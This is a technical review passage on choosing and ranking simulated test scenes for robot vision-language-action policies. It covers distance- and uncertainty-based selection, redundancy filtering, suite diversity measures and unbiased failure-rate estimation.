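A search concentrates on promising scenes instead of sampling evenly. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) applies such a search to drones and lane-keeping cars, not to robot arms. Each drone test is described by 19 numbers, which give the number of obstacles and the position, size and rotation of up to three of them. The drone fails if it comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. One simulation takes four to five minutes, so the method delays simulation for as long as possible.

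First, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best tests found so far, collects 10,000 tests that look difficult. It estimates difficulty from the length of the path that a standard planner finds around the obstacles, which takes less computation than simulating the test. The researchers then use these tests to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each test into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the test from it. Finally, a second evolutionary search alters the vectors, decodes them into tests and simulates those tests. Because the network was trained on difficult tests, the vectors tend to decode into difficult ones. The method found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the baselines.

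The distance between two of these short vectors measures how similar two tests are, but not how far either lies from a policy's training data. For a robot arm, though, the input distance could replace path length as the quick measure of difficulty. With the settings that Humeniuk and Khomh report, the first search evaluates about 250,000 tests. Simulating that many drone flights one after another would take about two years. Scoring that many tests at a tenth of a second each, the time that Keller and colleagues' fastest score needed, would take about seven hours, plus the time to render the images.

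Other searches run the policy throughout and learn from the outcomes. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, applied such a search to picking up a single object, varying which of seven objects it was, where it lay and how it was turned. After each rollout they retrained a small classifier, in the best versions a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict failure from those settings. One version gives every candidate scene the score

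$$\alpha\,p+(1-\alpha)\,d$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ is the distance to the nearest scene already tested, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distance is Euclidean and compares scene settings, not embeddings. The weight $\alpha$ grows with the number of tests already run, up to 0.85, so the search starts by spreading its tests out and later concentrates on likely failures. In a run of 200 tests it reaches its maximum at the 170th.

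The table shows the percentage of tests that failed, averaged over ten runs.

| Policy | Random scenes | Scenes far from earlier tests | Best learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

The last column slightly overstates the gains, because it gives the best of four variants for each policy, chosen after the results were known. But the gains on the first three policies are far too large to come from this selection alone. Spreading the tests out added at most 1.5 percentage points. This is not evidence against the hypothesis about training data, because a scene can be far from every earlier test and still be close to a demonstration.

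An input distance is available before the first rollout, so it could set the order of the early tests in such a search. The classifier needs at least one success and one failure before it can make any prediction, and its early predictions rest on only a few results. Later, the distance could be another input to the classifier, which would give it weight only if the distance predicted failure for the policy being tested.

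*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* instead uses the policy's embeddings to keep its test scenes varied. Its search varies settings such as object and camera poses and keeps an archive of scenes arranged by embedding. A new scene earns credit only if the policy fails in it more often than in earlier scenes with similar embeddings. The search measures these failure rates in actual rollouts.

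### Tests that no robot could pass

Some generated tests are impossible to pass. VLATest's random draw could produce tasks such as putting an apple inside a Coke can, or balancing one on a ball. Every policy fails such a test, so the failure gives no information about the policy.

Ranking by distance is likely to make this problem worse. Nobody can demonstrate an impossible task, so an impossible scene may well lie far from every demonstration. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated scenes are impossible. A random sample of 100 would contain about five of them, but the 100 most distant scenes could contain all 50, which would raise the failure rate. A search that maximises distance is riskier still, because it keeps moving towards the most extreme scenes the generator can produce.

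The easiest way to avoid invalid tests is to set rules. Wang and colleagues listed invalid objects for the two tasks in which the robot places one object on or in another. They kept objects at least 15 cm apart, which prevents collisions and rollouts that begin with the task already complete, such as with the apple already on the plate. They limited the camera's movement to keep the whole scene in view, and checked images from the brightest and dimmest settings to confirm that a person could still recognise the objects. Humeniuk and Khomh forbid obstacles that overlap or completely block the drone's route. People have to anticipate each problem to write rules like these, and have to extend the list of invalid objects whenever the database gains new ones.

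A stronger check is to have a different controller attempt the scene. In a simulator, a scripted controller can use the exact positions of the objects, so it does not have to recognise them in an image. If it lifts the mug, the task is possible. Liao and colleagues built a similar system to turn failures into new training data. After a failed test, their system assembles a sequence of scripted skills, calculates the joint angles that each gripper position requires, and plans a path without collisions. A successful repair also proves that the original test was possible to pass, but a failed repair does not prove that it was impossible, because the script itself may be at fault.

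The policy's own successes can also show that a scene is feasible, and one success in ten attempts is enough. *Red-Teaming* adjusts its failure rate for feasibility, so that scenes near the limit of the policy's abilities rank above those where it always fails. This method needs several rollouts per scene and misses some real defects. For example, a policy that fails every time the camera moves by 5 cm has a serious fault, but the method would give that fault low priority. Running a scripted controller once on each scene where the policy always fails could separate such faults from impossible scenes.

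### A ranking rule from classifier testing

Liao and colleagues rank scenes using a rule based on DATIS (Distance-Aware Test Input Selection), a 2024 method for choosing test inputs for classifiers. They do not rank by the plain distance to the nearest demonstrations.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, set out how DATIS works. For a new image $x$ with embedding $z$, it finds the $k$ training images with the nearest embeddings. Each of these neighbours votes for its own true label $y_j$, and nearer neighbours count for more. The support for a class $c$ is

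$$p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert z-z_j\rVert^2/\tau\right)\,\mathbb{1}[y_j=c]}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert z-z_j\rVert^2/\tau\right)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y_j=c]$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ has the label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The decay constant $\tau$ sets how quickly a vote loses weight with distance. The uncertainty score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the class that the classifier chose. If the classifier labels an image as a cat but most of the neighbours are dogs, the score is high.

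*MetaSel* (2025) notes that DATIS does not use the classifier's output probabilities. The DATIS score is the same whether the classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 99% or 51%. *CAFD* (2026) traces the weighted vote to an earlier score called NED, which Liao and colleagues also cite as the source of their weights.

Researchers disagree about how well DATIS works. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe it as better than earlier methods at finding faults. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its ranking step with many other methods on image and text classifiers. The step had an average rank of 7.9, while four simple scores computed from the output probabilities did better, with average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7. The comparison left out the second stage of DATIS, which removes redundant inputs, so it is a fair test only of the ranking.

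### The ranking step in VLAMotor

Liao and colleagues replace the labels with actions. For each candidate scene, they compute the cosine distance from the policy's fused hidden state to those of the training inputs and keep the $K$ nearest. If $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, that neighbour's normalised weight is

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(-d_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(-d_i/\tau)}$$

so the weights always add up to 1. The next step depends on how the policy represents actions.

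Policies such as OpenVLA and RT-1 choose from a fixed set of action values, which play the part of classes. The support $p_c$ for an action $c$ is the total weight of the neighbours whose demonstrated action was $c$. If the policy proposes $\hat c$, and $c'$ is the best-supported alternative, the uncertainty is

$$U=\frac{p_{c'}}{p_{\hat c}}$$

Policies such as π0.5 output continuous numbers, and two continuous actions are almost never identical. Here the support is a weighted average of how similar the proposed action $\hat a$ is to each neighbour's demonstrated action $a_j$:

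$$S(\hat a)=\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat a-a_j\rVert^2}{\gamma}\right),\qquad U=-\log\big(S(\hat a)+\epsilon\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity decreases as the actions differ, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The candidates with the highest $U$ fill the test budget, and a later step removes some of those that lie close together.

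Suppose a scene has three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the normalised weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first two neighbours have the proposed action and the third has a different one, the uncertainty for a discrete policy is 0.090/0.910, or about 0.10. If only the third has the proposed action and the first two both have the same different action, the uncertainty is 0.910/0.090, or about 10.

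For a continuous policy, suppose each neighbour's action either matches the proposal exactly or differs so much that its similarity is practically zero. The same two cases then give $-\log 0.910$, or about 0.09, and $-\log 0.090$, or about 2.4. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so a tester can use either to rank scenes for one policy but cannot compare an OpenVLA score with a π0.5 score.

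Larger values of $\tau$ make the weights more equal. At $\tau=1$ the three weights become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is nearly a simple majority vote. At $\tau=0.01$ the nearest neighbour has more than 99.9% of the weight. Liao and colleagues do not report their values of $\tau$, $\gamma$ or $K$, so it is hard to tell how equal the weights were in their experiments.

The ratio for discrete actions is undefined if no neighbour took the proposed action, because its definition includes no small constant to prevent division by zero. A typical action has seven parts: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. If a "class" means a particular combination of all seven, two demonstrations will rarely share one, so the ratio could often be undefined. The paper does not specify whether the score treats the parts together or separately.

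The continuous formula depends on units. With positions in metres, a 5 cm difference adds 0.0025 to the squared distance between two actions. If the gripper command runs from 0 to 1, proposing an open gripper where the demonstrator closed it adds 1. Unless somebody rescales the actions first, the gripper will dominate the score.

### One observation per scene

Liao and colleagues define the score for one observation and one instruction but don't state which moment of the rollout the observation comes from. Because they select the tests before running them, the method must in practice score only the first observation.

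This matters more for support than for plain distance, because support depends on the action the policy proposes at that moment. Demonstrations of a task often begin alike, with the arm leaving its rest position and moving towards the table. If the policy and all the neighbours begin this way, support will be high even in a scene where the robot will miss the handle 80 steps later. Comparing whole action chunks would include more of the approach, and so could distinguish movements that start alike and then diverge. The paper does not specify whether the comparison for π0.5 uses a single action or a chunk.

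### Agreement is not distance

Liao and colleagues describe their score as a candidate's distance to the nearest training sample. The formulas measure something else. Add the same amount $c$ to every distance, and each exponential changes by the same factor:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_j+c}{\tau}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{\tau}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_j}{\tau}\right)$$

The factor $\exp(-c/\tau)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each weight, so it cancels. In the example above, adding 0.5 changes the neighbours' distances from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each exponential shrinks to less than a hundredth of its previous value, but the weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the proposed action and the neighbours' actions also stay the same, so does the uncertainty. The same cancellation occurs in DATIS when a constant is added to every squared distance.

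The score therefore measures how much the proposed action differs from the actions in the nearest demonstrations, regardless of how near those demonstrations are. Their distances affect the score only through the differences between them, which determine each demonstration's weight.

In the fallen mug example, the nearest demonstrations all show upright mugs, and in each the gripper descends with its fingers level. If the policy proposes the same movement, it matches every neighbour, so the discrete score is 0 and the continuous score is almost 0. Since 0 is the lowest possible value for both, the scene goes to the bottom of the list, when a distance score should move scenes like this to the top.

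The reverse happens when demonstrators used two good methods. Suppose an upright mug stands in a spot covered by many demonstrations, and half of the neighbours' weight comes from demonstrations of grasping the handle and half from demonstrations of grasping the rim. If the policy chooses the handle, the discrete score is 0.5/0.5, or 1, which is ten times the score in the example where the first two neighbours agreed. For a continuous policy the score is about 0.7. Both scores rank this ordinary scene above the fallen mug, because the formula counts a choice between two good grasps as a lack of support.

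Comparing actions does have an advantage over plain distance, which stays the same whatever the policy proposes. In the earlier example of two grasps, if the squared distance between them is $4\gamma$, a continuous policy that commits to one of them scores about 0.68. A policy that averages them, and so achieves neither grasp, scores 1.0. The policy that is about to fail gets the higher score, even though the scene is familiar and the plain distance is the same in both cases.

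Support and distance may still be correlated in practice. The neighbours of a remote scene may come from several different situations, so their actions may differ more often, and the policy's own action may be more erratic there. This depends on the policy and the data, and the formula does not guarantee it. So even if high-scoring scenes fail often, that is evidence that disagreement with nearby demonstrations predicts failure, not that distance does.

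### Reporting distance beside support

A simple remedy, suggested here but untested, is to report two numbers for each scene: the support for the proposed action and the average distance to the same $K$ neighbours. The second number needs no extra search because the method has already computed those distances. A tester could read the two numbers as follows.

| | Neighbours support the action | Neighbours do not support the action |
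|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours are close** | Familiar scene and usual action: low priority | Either a poor action or one of several good methods: look at the neighbours' actions |
| **Neighbours are far** | Unfamiliar scene with a familiar response, like the fallen mug: worth testing | Unfamiliar scene and unsupported action: test first, once the scene has passed the validity check |

A tester who needs a single number could instead add an imaginary neighbour that sits at a fixed distance and always disagrees with the proposed action. Its share of the vote grows from almost none to almost all as the real neighbours get further away. For example, if the three neighbours at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all agree with the action and the imaginary one is at 0.3, the support is 0.92 and the continuous score is about 0.09. If the real neighbours are each 0.5 further away, the support falls to 0.07 and the score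 rises to about 2.7, whereas the original formula gives a score of practically 0 in both cases. The tester would have to choose the fixed distance, perhaps by checking how far apart scenes from separate demonstrations usually are.

Research on classifiers gives some reason to expect that combining the two kinds of information would help. Li and colleagues criticise DATIS on similar grounds, arguing that it detects confusion between classes but may miss unusual inputs on which the classifier is confident. Their method, DuFP, combines an ambiguity score with an atypicality score. The ambiguity score, like that of DATIS, compares the chosen class with its strongest rival. The atypicality score rises with the input's distance from training examples of the chosen class, so it responds to a uniform shift. Li and colleagues take the logarithm of each score, rescale both to run from 0 to 1 over the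 set of candidates, and add them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

On six image and text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and a deliberately misleading version, DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 comparisons and second in the other four. DuFP also estimates density differently from DATIS, so these results alone do not show that adding distance caused the improvement. A further experiment tested this by changing only the weight. Intermediate values usually gave the best results, with ambiguity providing most of the signal and atypicality correcting some of its mistakes.

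The best weight varied between datasets. For one with 100 classes and few examples of each, the selected weight for atypicality was only 0.01, which Li and colleagues attribute to sparse data within each class. Robot demonstrations may be similarly sparse. DuFP also needs a predicted class, so it does not apply directly to policies that output continuous actions. A robotics team combining distance and support would have to set the weight using rollouts with known outcomes.

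## Removing redundant tests

Whichever score a tester uses to rank scenes, the top of the list tends to contain many versions of the same test. If two scenes differ only in that the mug is 2 mm further left in one, their embeddings, their nearest demonstrations and the actions the policy proposes are all almost identical. They therefore get almost the same score, and if one ranks near the top, the other probably will too.

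Suppose a pool of 1,000 random scenes includes 40 with the mug near the left edge of the table, where demonstrations are scarce, and all 40 score highly. If the tester runs the 100 highest-scoring scenes, 40 of those tests will have the mug in this area. If the policy always fails there by closing the gripper too early, the tester learns this from the first rollout and very little from the other 39.

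Image classifiers have the same problem. The images a classifier is uncertain about tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out that many of these images resemble one another. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of test suites chosen by four selection methods. DeepGini, which ranks images by uncertainty alone, chose the least varied suite in 11 of 18 comparisons.

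DATIS, the classifier method behind VLAMotor's ranking, therefore has a second step that removes selected inputs that may reveal the same fault, based on the distances among them (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*). Liao and colleagues do the same for robot policies.

### Do nearby tests share a defect?

This step assumes that a policy responds similarly to scenes with similar embeddings, so a mistake it makes in one scene will probably recur in a neighbouring one. That assumption can fail in two ways.

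Nearby tests can expose different defects. Feature collapse, for instance, may give a full mug and an empty one the same embedding. The policy might drop the empty mug because it grips too low and spill the full one because it moves too fast. A distance-based filter would delete one of these tests, leaving one defect undetected.

Tests that are far apart can also expose the same defect. A policy that always closes the gripper 1 cm too high will miss mugs at opposite ends of the table. The embeddings of those scenes may be far apart, so the filter would keep both tests.

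One can check the assumption by grouping failures by cause and seeing whether the groups match the neighbourhoods. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) did something close to this for image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped misclassified images by similarity, using features from a separate network, VGG-16, along with each image's true label and the wrong label it received. For one digit classifier, more than 9,000 misclassified images formed 85 groups.

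To test whether the failures in each group had a common cause, they retrained the classifier on its original data plus 85% of the images in one group, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other groups. The original classifier had misclassified all these images. Across the ten largest groups, a retrained 12-layer network correctly classified 67% of the held-out images from the group used in retraining, compared with 28% of the images from other groups. For a second network, the figures were 69% and 30%.

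The gap suggests that the groups reflect different causes, though imperfectly, because repairing one group also fixed over a quarter of the errors elsewhere. Retraining alone may have fixed some of those errors, since two training runs rarely produce identical mistakes. The groups also depended on the labels and on another network's features, so the result does not show that distance in the tested network's own embedding space would sort the failures equally well.

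People could watch videos of a robot policy's failed rollouts and label the cause of each failure, such as a missed grasp, a slip or the wrong object, without seeing the embeddings. With five equally common causes, two randomly chosen failures would share one about 20% of the time. Distance is a good guide to redundancy if nearest neighbours share a cause 80% of the time, but if they share one only 25% of the time, the filter is deleting tests almost at random. Repeating the calculation for pairs at different distances would also show how close two tests have to be before one is redundant.

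Liao and colleagues do not report such a check, but the procedure they used for their manual analyses could supply the labels for one. Two groups of researchers labelled cases independently, and a third group settled disagreements. Agreement averaged 0.764 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### VLAMotor's filter

VLAMotor first takes the most uncertain candidates, up to the test budget $\beta$. For each test $x$ in this preliminary set, it finds the $K_R$ nearest neighbours within the set and adds up their cosine distances:

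$$R(x)=\sum_{x_j\in\mathcal N_R(x)} d(x,x_j)$$

A low sum means the test has close neighbours. VLAMotor removes tests with low sums. If fewer than $\beta$ are left, it adds the most uncertain candidates from the rest of the pool until there are $\beta$.

Liao and colleagues do not give a value for $K_R$ or a threshold for a low sum. They write that the strength of the filter depends on the budget, but their pseudocode filters with a function, REFINE, that they do not define. A small example shows why these details matter.

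Suppose there are five tests and $K_R=2$, so each test's sum is the total of its distances to its two nearest tests. Two of the tests are near-duplicates, only 0.01 apart, and every other pair is 0.2 apart. Each near-duplicate has a sum of 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, and each of the other three tests has a sum of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40. A filter that removes every test with a sum below 0.3 in a single pass deletes both near-duplicates. If they were the only tests that exposed some defect, the remaining tests no longer expose it.

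Removing one test at a time avoids this. Once one twin is gone, the other's two nearest neighbours are both 0.2 away, so its sum rises to 0.40 and it stays in the suite. The pseudocode computes all the sums once, before filtering, which suggests a single pass, but REFINE could recompute them.

A large $K_R$ can also make twins harder to detect. In a larger set with the same distances and $K_R=10$, each twin's sum would be 0.01 + 9 × 0.2 = 1.81, compared with 2.00 for the other tests. Variation in real distances could easily hide this difference of about 10%, and the filter might then delete a distinct test near the middle of the set while keeping both twins.

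Refilling the suite can then bring duplicates back. The preliminary set starts at exactly the budget, so every removal leaves a gap to fill. The deleted tests outrank every candidate that the method did not select, so the refill will restore them if they return to the pool. Even if they are excluded, the refill may add near-copies of tests already in the suite, because the procedure does not check replacements for redundancy. In the example, a third copy of the twins could fill one of the gaps they left.

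### Adding tests one at a time

The tester can avoid both problems by building the suite one test at a time instead of removing tests from it. A simple way is to go down the ranked list and accept a test only if it lies at least $\epsilon$ from every test accepted so far, stopping when the budget is full. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the tester accepts the more uncertain twin, rejects the other, accepts the remaining three tests, and then continues down the list for a fifth.

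*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* thins out training data with a similar rule and notes the drawback that the user must set a distance and cannot directly choose how many inputs to keep. In test selection, too large an $\epsilon$ exhausts the pool before the budget is full, and too small an $\epsilon$ lets near-copies through.

Greedy farthest-point selection needs no threshold. It starts with one test, such as the most uncertain, and then repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest selected test is farthest away. Suppose it starts with one of the twins and must select four tests in total. The other twin is 0.01 away and the remaining three tests are all 0.2 away, so the method adds those three, in any order, and leaves out the second twin.

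The method also guarantees that the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest selected test is at most twice the smallest possible for a suite of the same size. Suppose this distance is $r$ after $\beta$ choices. The candidate at that distance and the $\beta$ selected tests are then all at least $r$ apart, because each new test was at least $r$ from the earlier ones. In any other suite of $\beta$ tests, at least two of these $\beta+1$ scenes must share the same nearest test, so at least one of them is $r/2$ or more from it.

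This argument relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not satisfy. The tester can instead scale every embedding to length 1 and use straight-line distance, which ranks pairs in the same order. The selection takes little computation because, after each choice, the program only compares the remaining candidates with the newest test. For $N$ candidates with embeddings of $d$ numbers, that takes about $N\beta d$ multiplications in total.

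Farthest-point selection strongly favors outliers, which may include impossible scenes when the pool is generated. It also uses uncertainty only for the first choice, so it can fill a suite with varied tests that the policy passes. A compromise is to apply it only to a shortlist of valid, uncertain scenes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe SETS, a test selection method for classifiers that shortlists three times as many uncertain inputs as the budget allows, then selects from them for variety. They warn that this shortlisting can discard useful inputs.

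### Measuring the variety of a whole suite

Pairwise distances do not fully describe how varied a suite is. Geometric diversity scores the suite as a whole. If $F$ is a matrix with one row of features for each test in the suite $S$, then

$$GD(S)=\det(FF^\top)$$

This is the squared volume of the slant-sided box whose edges are the feature vectors. If two vectors point in almost the same direction, the box is nearly flat and its volume is close to zero.

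For vectors of length 1, the entries of $FF^\top$ are cosine similarities, which equal 1 minus the cosine distance. Two tests 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.8, so their geometric diversity is $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The twins have a similarity of 0.99, so theirs is $1-0.99^2\approx0.02$. Three tests that are all 0.2 apart score about 0.104. If two of the three are the twins and the third is still 0.2 from each, the score drops to about 0.007.

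In the 2021 study, Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that the determinant is zero if a suite contains an exact duplicate, however varied the other tests are, or if it has more tests than features. They remove duplicates first. They also use the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant itself can be too large for a computer to store.

They also measured whether more varied suites reveal more faults, counting each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. For each of several suite sizes, they drew 60 random suites and correlated geometric diversity with the number of faults. The rank correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 across four classifiers, three of digits or photographs and one of clothing. The relationship is consistent but weak, and a varied suite can still consist mostly of images the classifier gets right.

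DeepGD, the 2024 method, therefore searches for suites of varied images on which the classifier's predictions are uncertain. It measures the uncertainty of one image as $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$. Two equally likely classes give 0.5, and a 99% certain prediction gives about 0.02. DeepGD averages this uncertainty over the suite's images and measures the suite's variety by its geometric diversity.

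There are too many possible suites to score them all, so DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 700 random suites and runs for 300 generations. To combine two suites, it sorts each by uncertainty and joins their most uncertain parts. It also replaces a few images that have low uncertainty and add little variety. The search ends with a set of suites, none of which is better than another on both goals. DeepGD picks the one closest to an ideal point that combines the best value found for each goal.

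Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six pairs of a classifier and an image dataset. They divided the number of distinct faults each suite revealed by the most it could have revealed, which is the smaller of the suite's size and the total number of faults. The table shows their results averaged over the six pairs.

| How the method selects images | Faults found with 100 tests | Faults found with 500 tests |
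|---|---|---|
| At random | 12% | 31% |
| Surprise adequacy, likelihood-based (LSA) | 27% | 49% |
| Surprise adequacy, distance-based (DSA) | 30% | 56% |
| Lowest probability for the predicted class | 44% | 70% |
| DeepGini (uncertainty alone) | 42% | 68% |
| DeepGD (uncertainty and variety) | 47% | 72% |

With 100 tests, both versions of surprise adequacy, which compare an image with the training data, found at least twice as many faults as random selection. Scores based on the classifier's own probabilities found even more. DeepGD, which adds variety, improved on the better of the two simple probability scores by only 2 or 3 percentage points on average, although it beat DeepGini by 14 points on one digit classifier. It took 200 to 850 seconds to choose a suite, compared with about 5 seconds for the simple scores. The extra time would be small in robot testing, where 43 simulated rollouts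 at 20 seconds each take about 850 seconds.

The fault counts may favour DeepGD, because it measures variety with the same VGG-16 features used to form the groups of errors that stand for faults. A method that spreads its images out in that feature space has an advantage when the score counts how many regions of the space contain errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that the groups of errors differ a good deal from the groups in the whole dataset. In 2021 they also found no significant positive correlation between the number of ordinary image groups a suite covered and the number of faults it revealed. Their repair experiment offers more independent support for DeepGD. Still, the evidence comes from image classifiers, and nobody has shown that a similar search finds more distinct defects in a robot policy.

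The concept-based diversity that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues proposed in January 2026 aims to measure variety with less computation. It uses a vision-language model, a network that places images and phrases in the same embedding space, to find the ten concepts closest to each image. If $p_c$ is concept $c$'s share of all the concepts assigned to the suite, the suite's diversity is the entropy

$$CBD(S)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

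As a simplified example, suppose each image matches two concepts. A pair of images that both match "mug" and "table" scores 1. If one image matches "mug" and "table" and the other matches "bowl" and "shelf", the pair scores 2.

The selection method ranks images by uncertainty and fills the first tenth of the budget from the top of the list. It then continues down the list, accepting an image only if it raises the entropy. Selecting 20% of the candidates from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, took 154 seconds after a one-time setup of about an hour. DeepGD took about 65 hours, even with 10 generations of search instead of its usual 300.

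Concept-based diversity tracked geometric diversity closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 when the concepts came from the model CLIP. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues judged the selected images by how much further training on them improved a classifier. Their method beat the alternatives on all three datasets. On ImageNet it achieved on average 38% of the improvement that training on every candidate would have brought, about 6 percentage points more than the next best method. However, they did not count distinct faults, and images that are useful for training may not be the ones that expose the most defects.

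If a robot policy doesn't output class probabilities, a tester could rank scenes by another uncertainty score. But measuring variety by concepts such as "mug" and "table" could still miss a 3 cm shift in the mug's position that makes the robot fail, because those concepts describe the scene equally well wherever the mug stands.

### Judging a compact suite

The number of distinct causes of failure per test is a better measure of how much a tester learns from a suite than the failure rate. If 70 of 100 tests fail because of one defect, the tester learns less than if 40 of 100 fail for ten different reasons. The first suite has the higher failure rate but finds only 0.01 causes per test, compared with 0.10 for the second.

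The count depends on how finely people divide the causes. "Missed the handle" might be one cause, or two if the robot sometimes passes to the left and sometimes to the right. The ratio also favours short suites, since a suite of one failed test gets the maximum score of 1. Dividing by the largest number of faults the suite could have revealed, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do, makes comparisons between suites of different sizes fairer, but finding the total number of faults requires running the whole pool of tests. Neither version measures how often a defect will matter or how much damage it could do.

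Liao and colleagues instead measure the diversity of their suites by trajectory coverage, and report a gain over random scenes. Despite its name, this measure is the share of the desk that the target objects cover, not a description of the robot's path. Wang and colleagues, who used it to check their random scenes, adapted it from tests of autonomous driving. They call it a pragmatic choice because they found no coverage measure designed for VLAs or robot manipulation.

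Trajectory coverage is easy to compute and shows whether a suite leaves part of the desk untested. However, it does not measure the object's orientation, the lighting, the camera or the outcome of the rollout. A hundred tests at different positions can have high coverage even if they all fail because the gripper closes too early. Coverage can also be almost zero for twenty tests that vary only the lighting and the mug's angle, although these may reveal several defects. A gain in coverage is therefore weak evidence that a filter has removed redundant tests.

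### Finding defects and estimating a failure rate

A test suite that is good at finding defects gives a misleading estimate of how often the policy fails. Suppose the policy would fail in 100 of 1,000 candidate scenes, a rate of 10%. If the tester selects 100 scenes and the selection works well, perhaps 60 of those tests will fail. This 60% rate applies only to the selected tests, and it is high because the tester looked for failures. A random sample of 100 scenes would give about 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

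Removing near-copies also distorts the measured failure rate, sometimes in the opposite direction. If the policy fails in 60 nearly identical scenes that make up 6% of the pool, a suite that keeps only one of them no longer reflects how common that situation is.

The bias can also affect comparisons between policies. Liao and colleagues tested their original policies on 1,200 selected scenes and the fine-tuned versions on 1,200 newly generated ones. They do not say whether the new scenes went through the same selection. If they did not, part of the measured improvement may come from easier tests.

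A tester who wants both defects and a failure rate can give every scene a known, non-zero chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. If scene $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of entering the suite $S$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, an unbiased estimate of the failure rate over all $N$ scenes in the pool is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

For example, the tester could randomly choose 50 of the 100 most uncertain scenes and 50 of the other 900. If 30 of the first 50 fail and 2 of the second 50 fail, the raw failure rate is 32%. Each failure in the first group stands for 2 scenes and each in the second for 18, so the corrected estimate is (60 + 36)/1,000, or 9.6%. The tester can't make this correction after running only the 100 most uncertain scenes, because the other 900 had no chance of being chosen.

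Some methods for testing classifiers choose tests specifically to estimate accuracy. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite two, Cross Entropy-based Sampling and Confidence-based Stratified Sampling, which matched the precision of random sampling with about half as many labelled images. Such an estimate measures accuracy on the pool the tests came from, and it applies to a robot's real work only if the generator produces each kind of scene about as often as the robot will encounter it.

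## What suites selected by distance have found

In the main experiments on this kind of test selection for robot policies, Liao and colleagues ran VLAMotor in simulation on three VLAs: RT-1-X, OpenVLA and π0.5. Each policy attempted four tasks: picking up an object, moving one object to another, putting one on top of another, and putting one into another. For each combination of policy and task, VLAMotor selected 100 scenes from a pool that VLATest had generated at random. The policies failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests, or 92.3%.

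| Policy | Pick up | Move to | Put on | Put into | Failures in 400 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 85 | 86 | 100 | 91 | 362 |
| OpenVLA | 91 | 82 | 100 | 88 | 361 |
| π0.5 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 96 | 385 |

These failure rates reveal little about the selection method until one knows how often the same policies fail on scenes that nobody selected.

### The gain over random scenes

VLATest does not support π0.5, so Liao and colleagues made this comparison on the other two policies. RT-1-X and OpenVLA failed 669 of 800 random scenes (83.6%) and 723 of 800 selected ones (90.4%), a difference of 6.8 percentage points. If the rollouts were independent, this difference is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The selection also could not favor harder tasks, because both suites had 100 scenes for each task.

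The two policies already failed most of the random scenes, which limits how many more failures any ranking could find. They passed only 131, so a perfect selection could have produced at most 131 more failures. VLAMotor cut the number of passing tests from 131 to 77, which is a 41% fall in passes but only an 8% rise in failures.

Gains at different base rates are easier to compare using the odds of failure, the number of failures per success. Selection raised the odds from 5.1 to 9.4, a factor of 1.8. The best learned search in the study by Kanwal and colleagues raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 95.3% to 97.5%, which multiplied the odds by 1.9. For GR00T-N1.6, which failed in 35.6% of random scenes, the factor was 3.4. The comparison is rough because that search covered a single task and learned from rollouts as it ran.

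Liao and colleagues tested no policy reliable enough to fail in only 10% of random scenes, so their results don't show whether the factor of 1.8 holds for one. If it does, such a policy would fail in about 18% of selected scenes.

Liao and colleagues attribute 58 of the 92 passing tests to the generator, which is hard to reconcile with the base rate. If 83.6% of scenes lead to failure, a pool of 120 contains about 100 failures, enough to fill the budget for one policy and task. Even at a base rate of 50%, a pool of 200 would be enough. They do not state the size of their pool, but unless it was barely larger than the budget, errors in the ranking and randomness in the rollouts probably explain more of the passing tests than the generator does.

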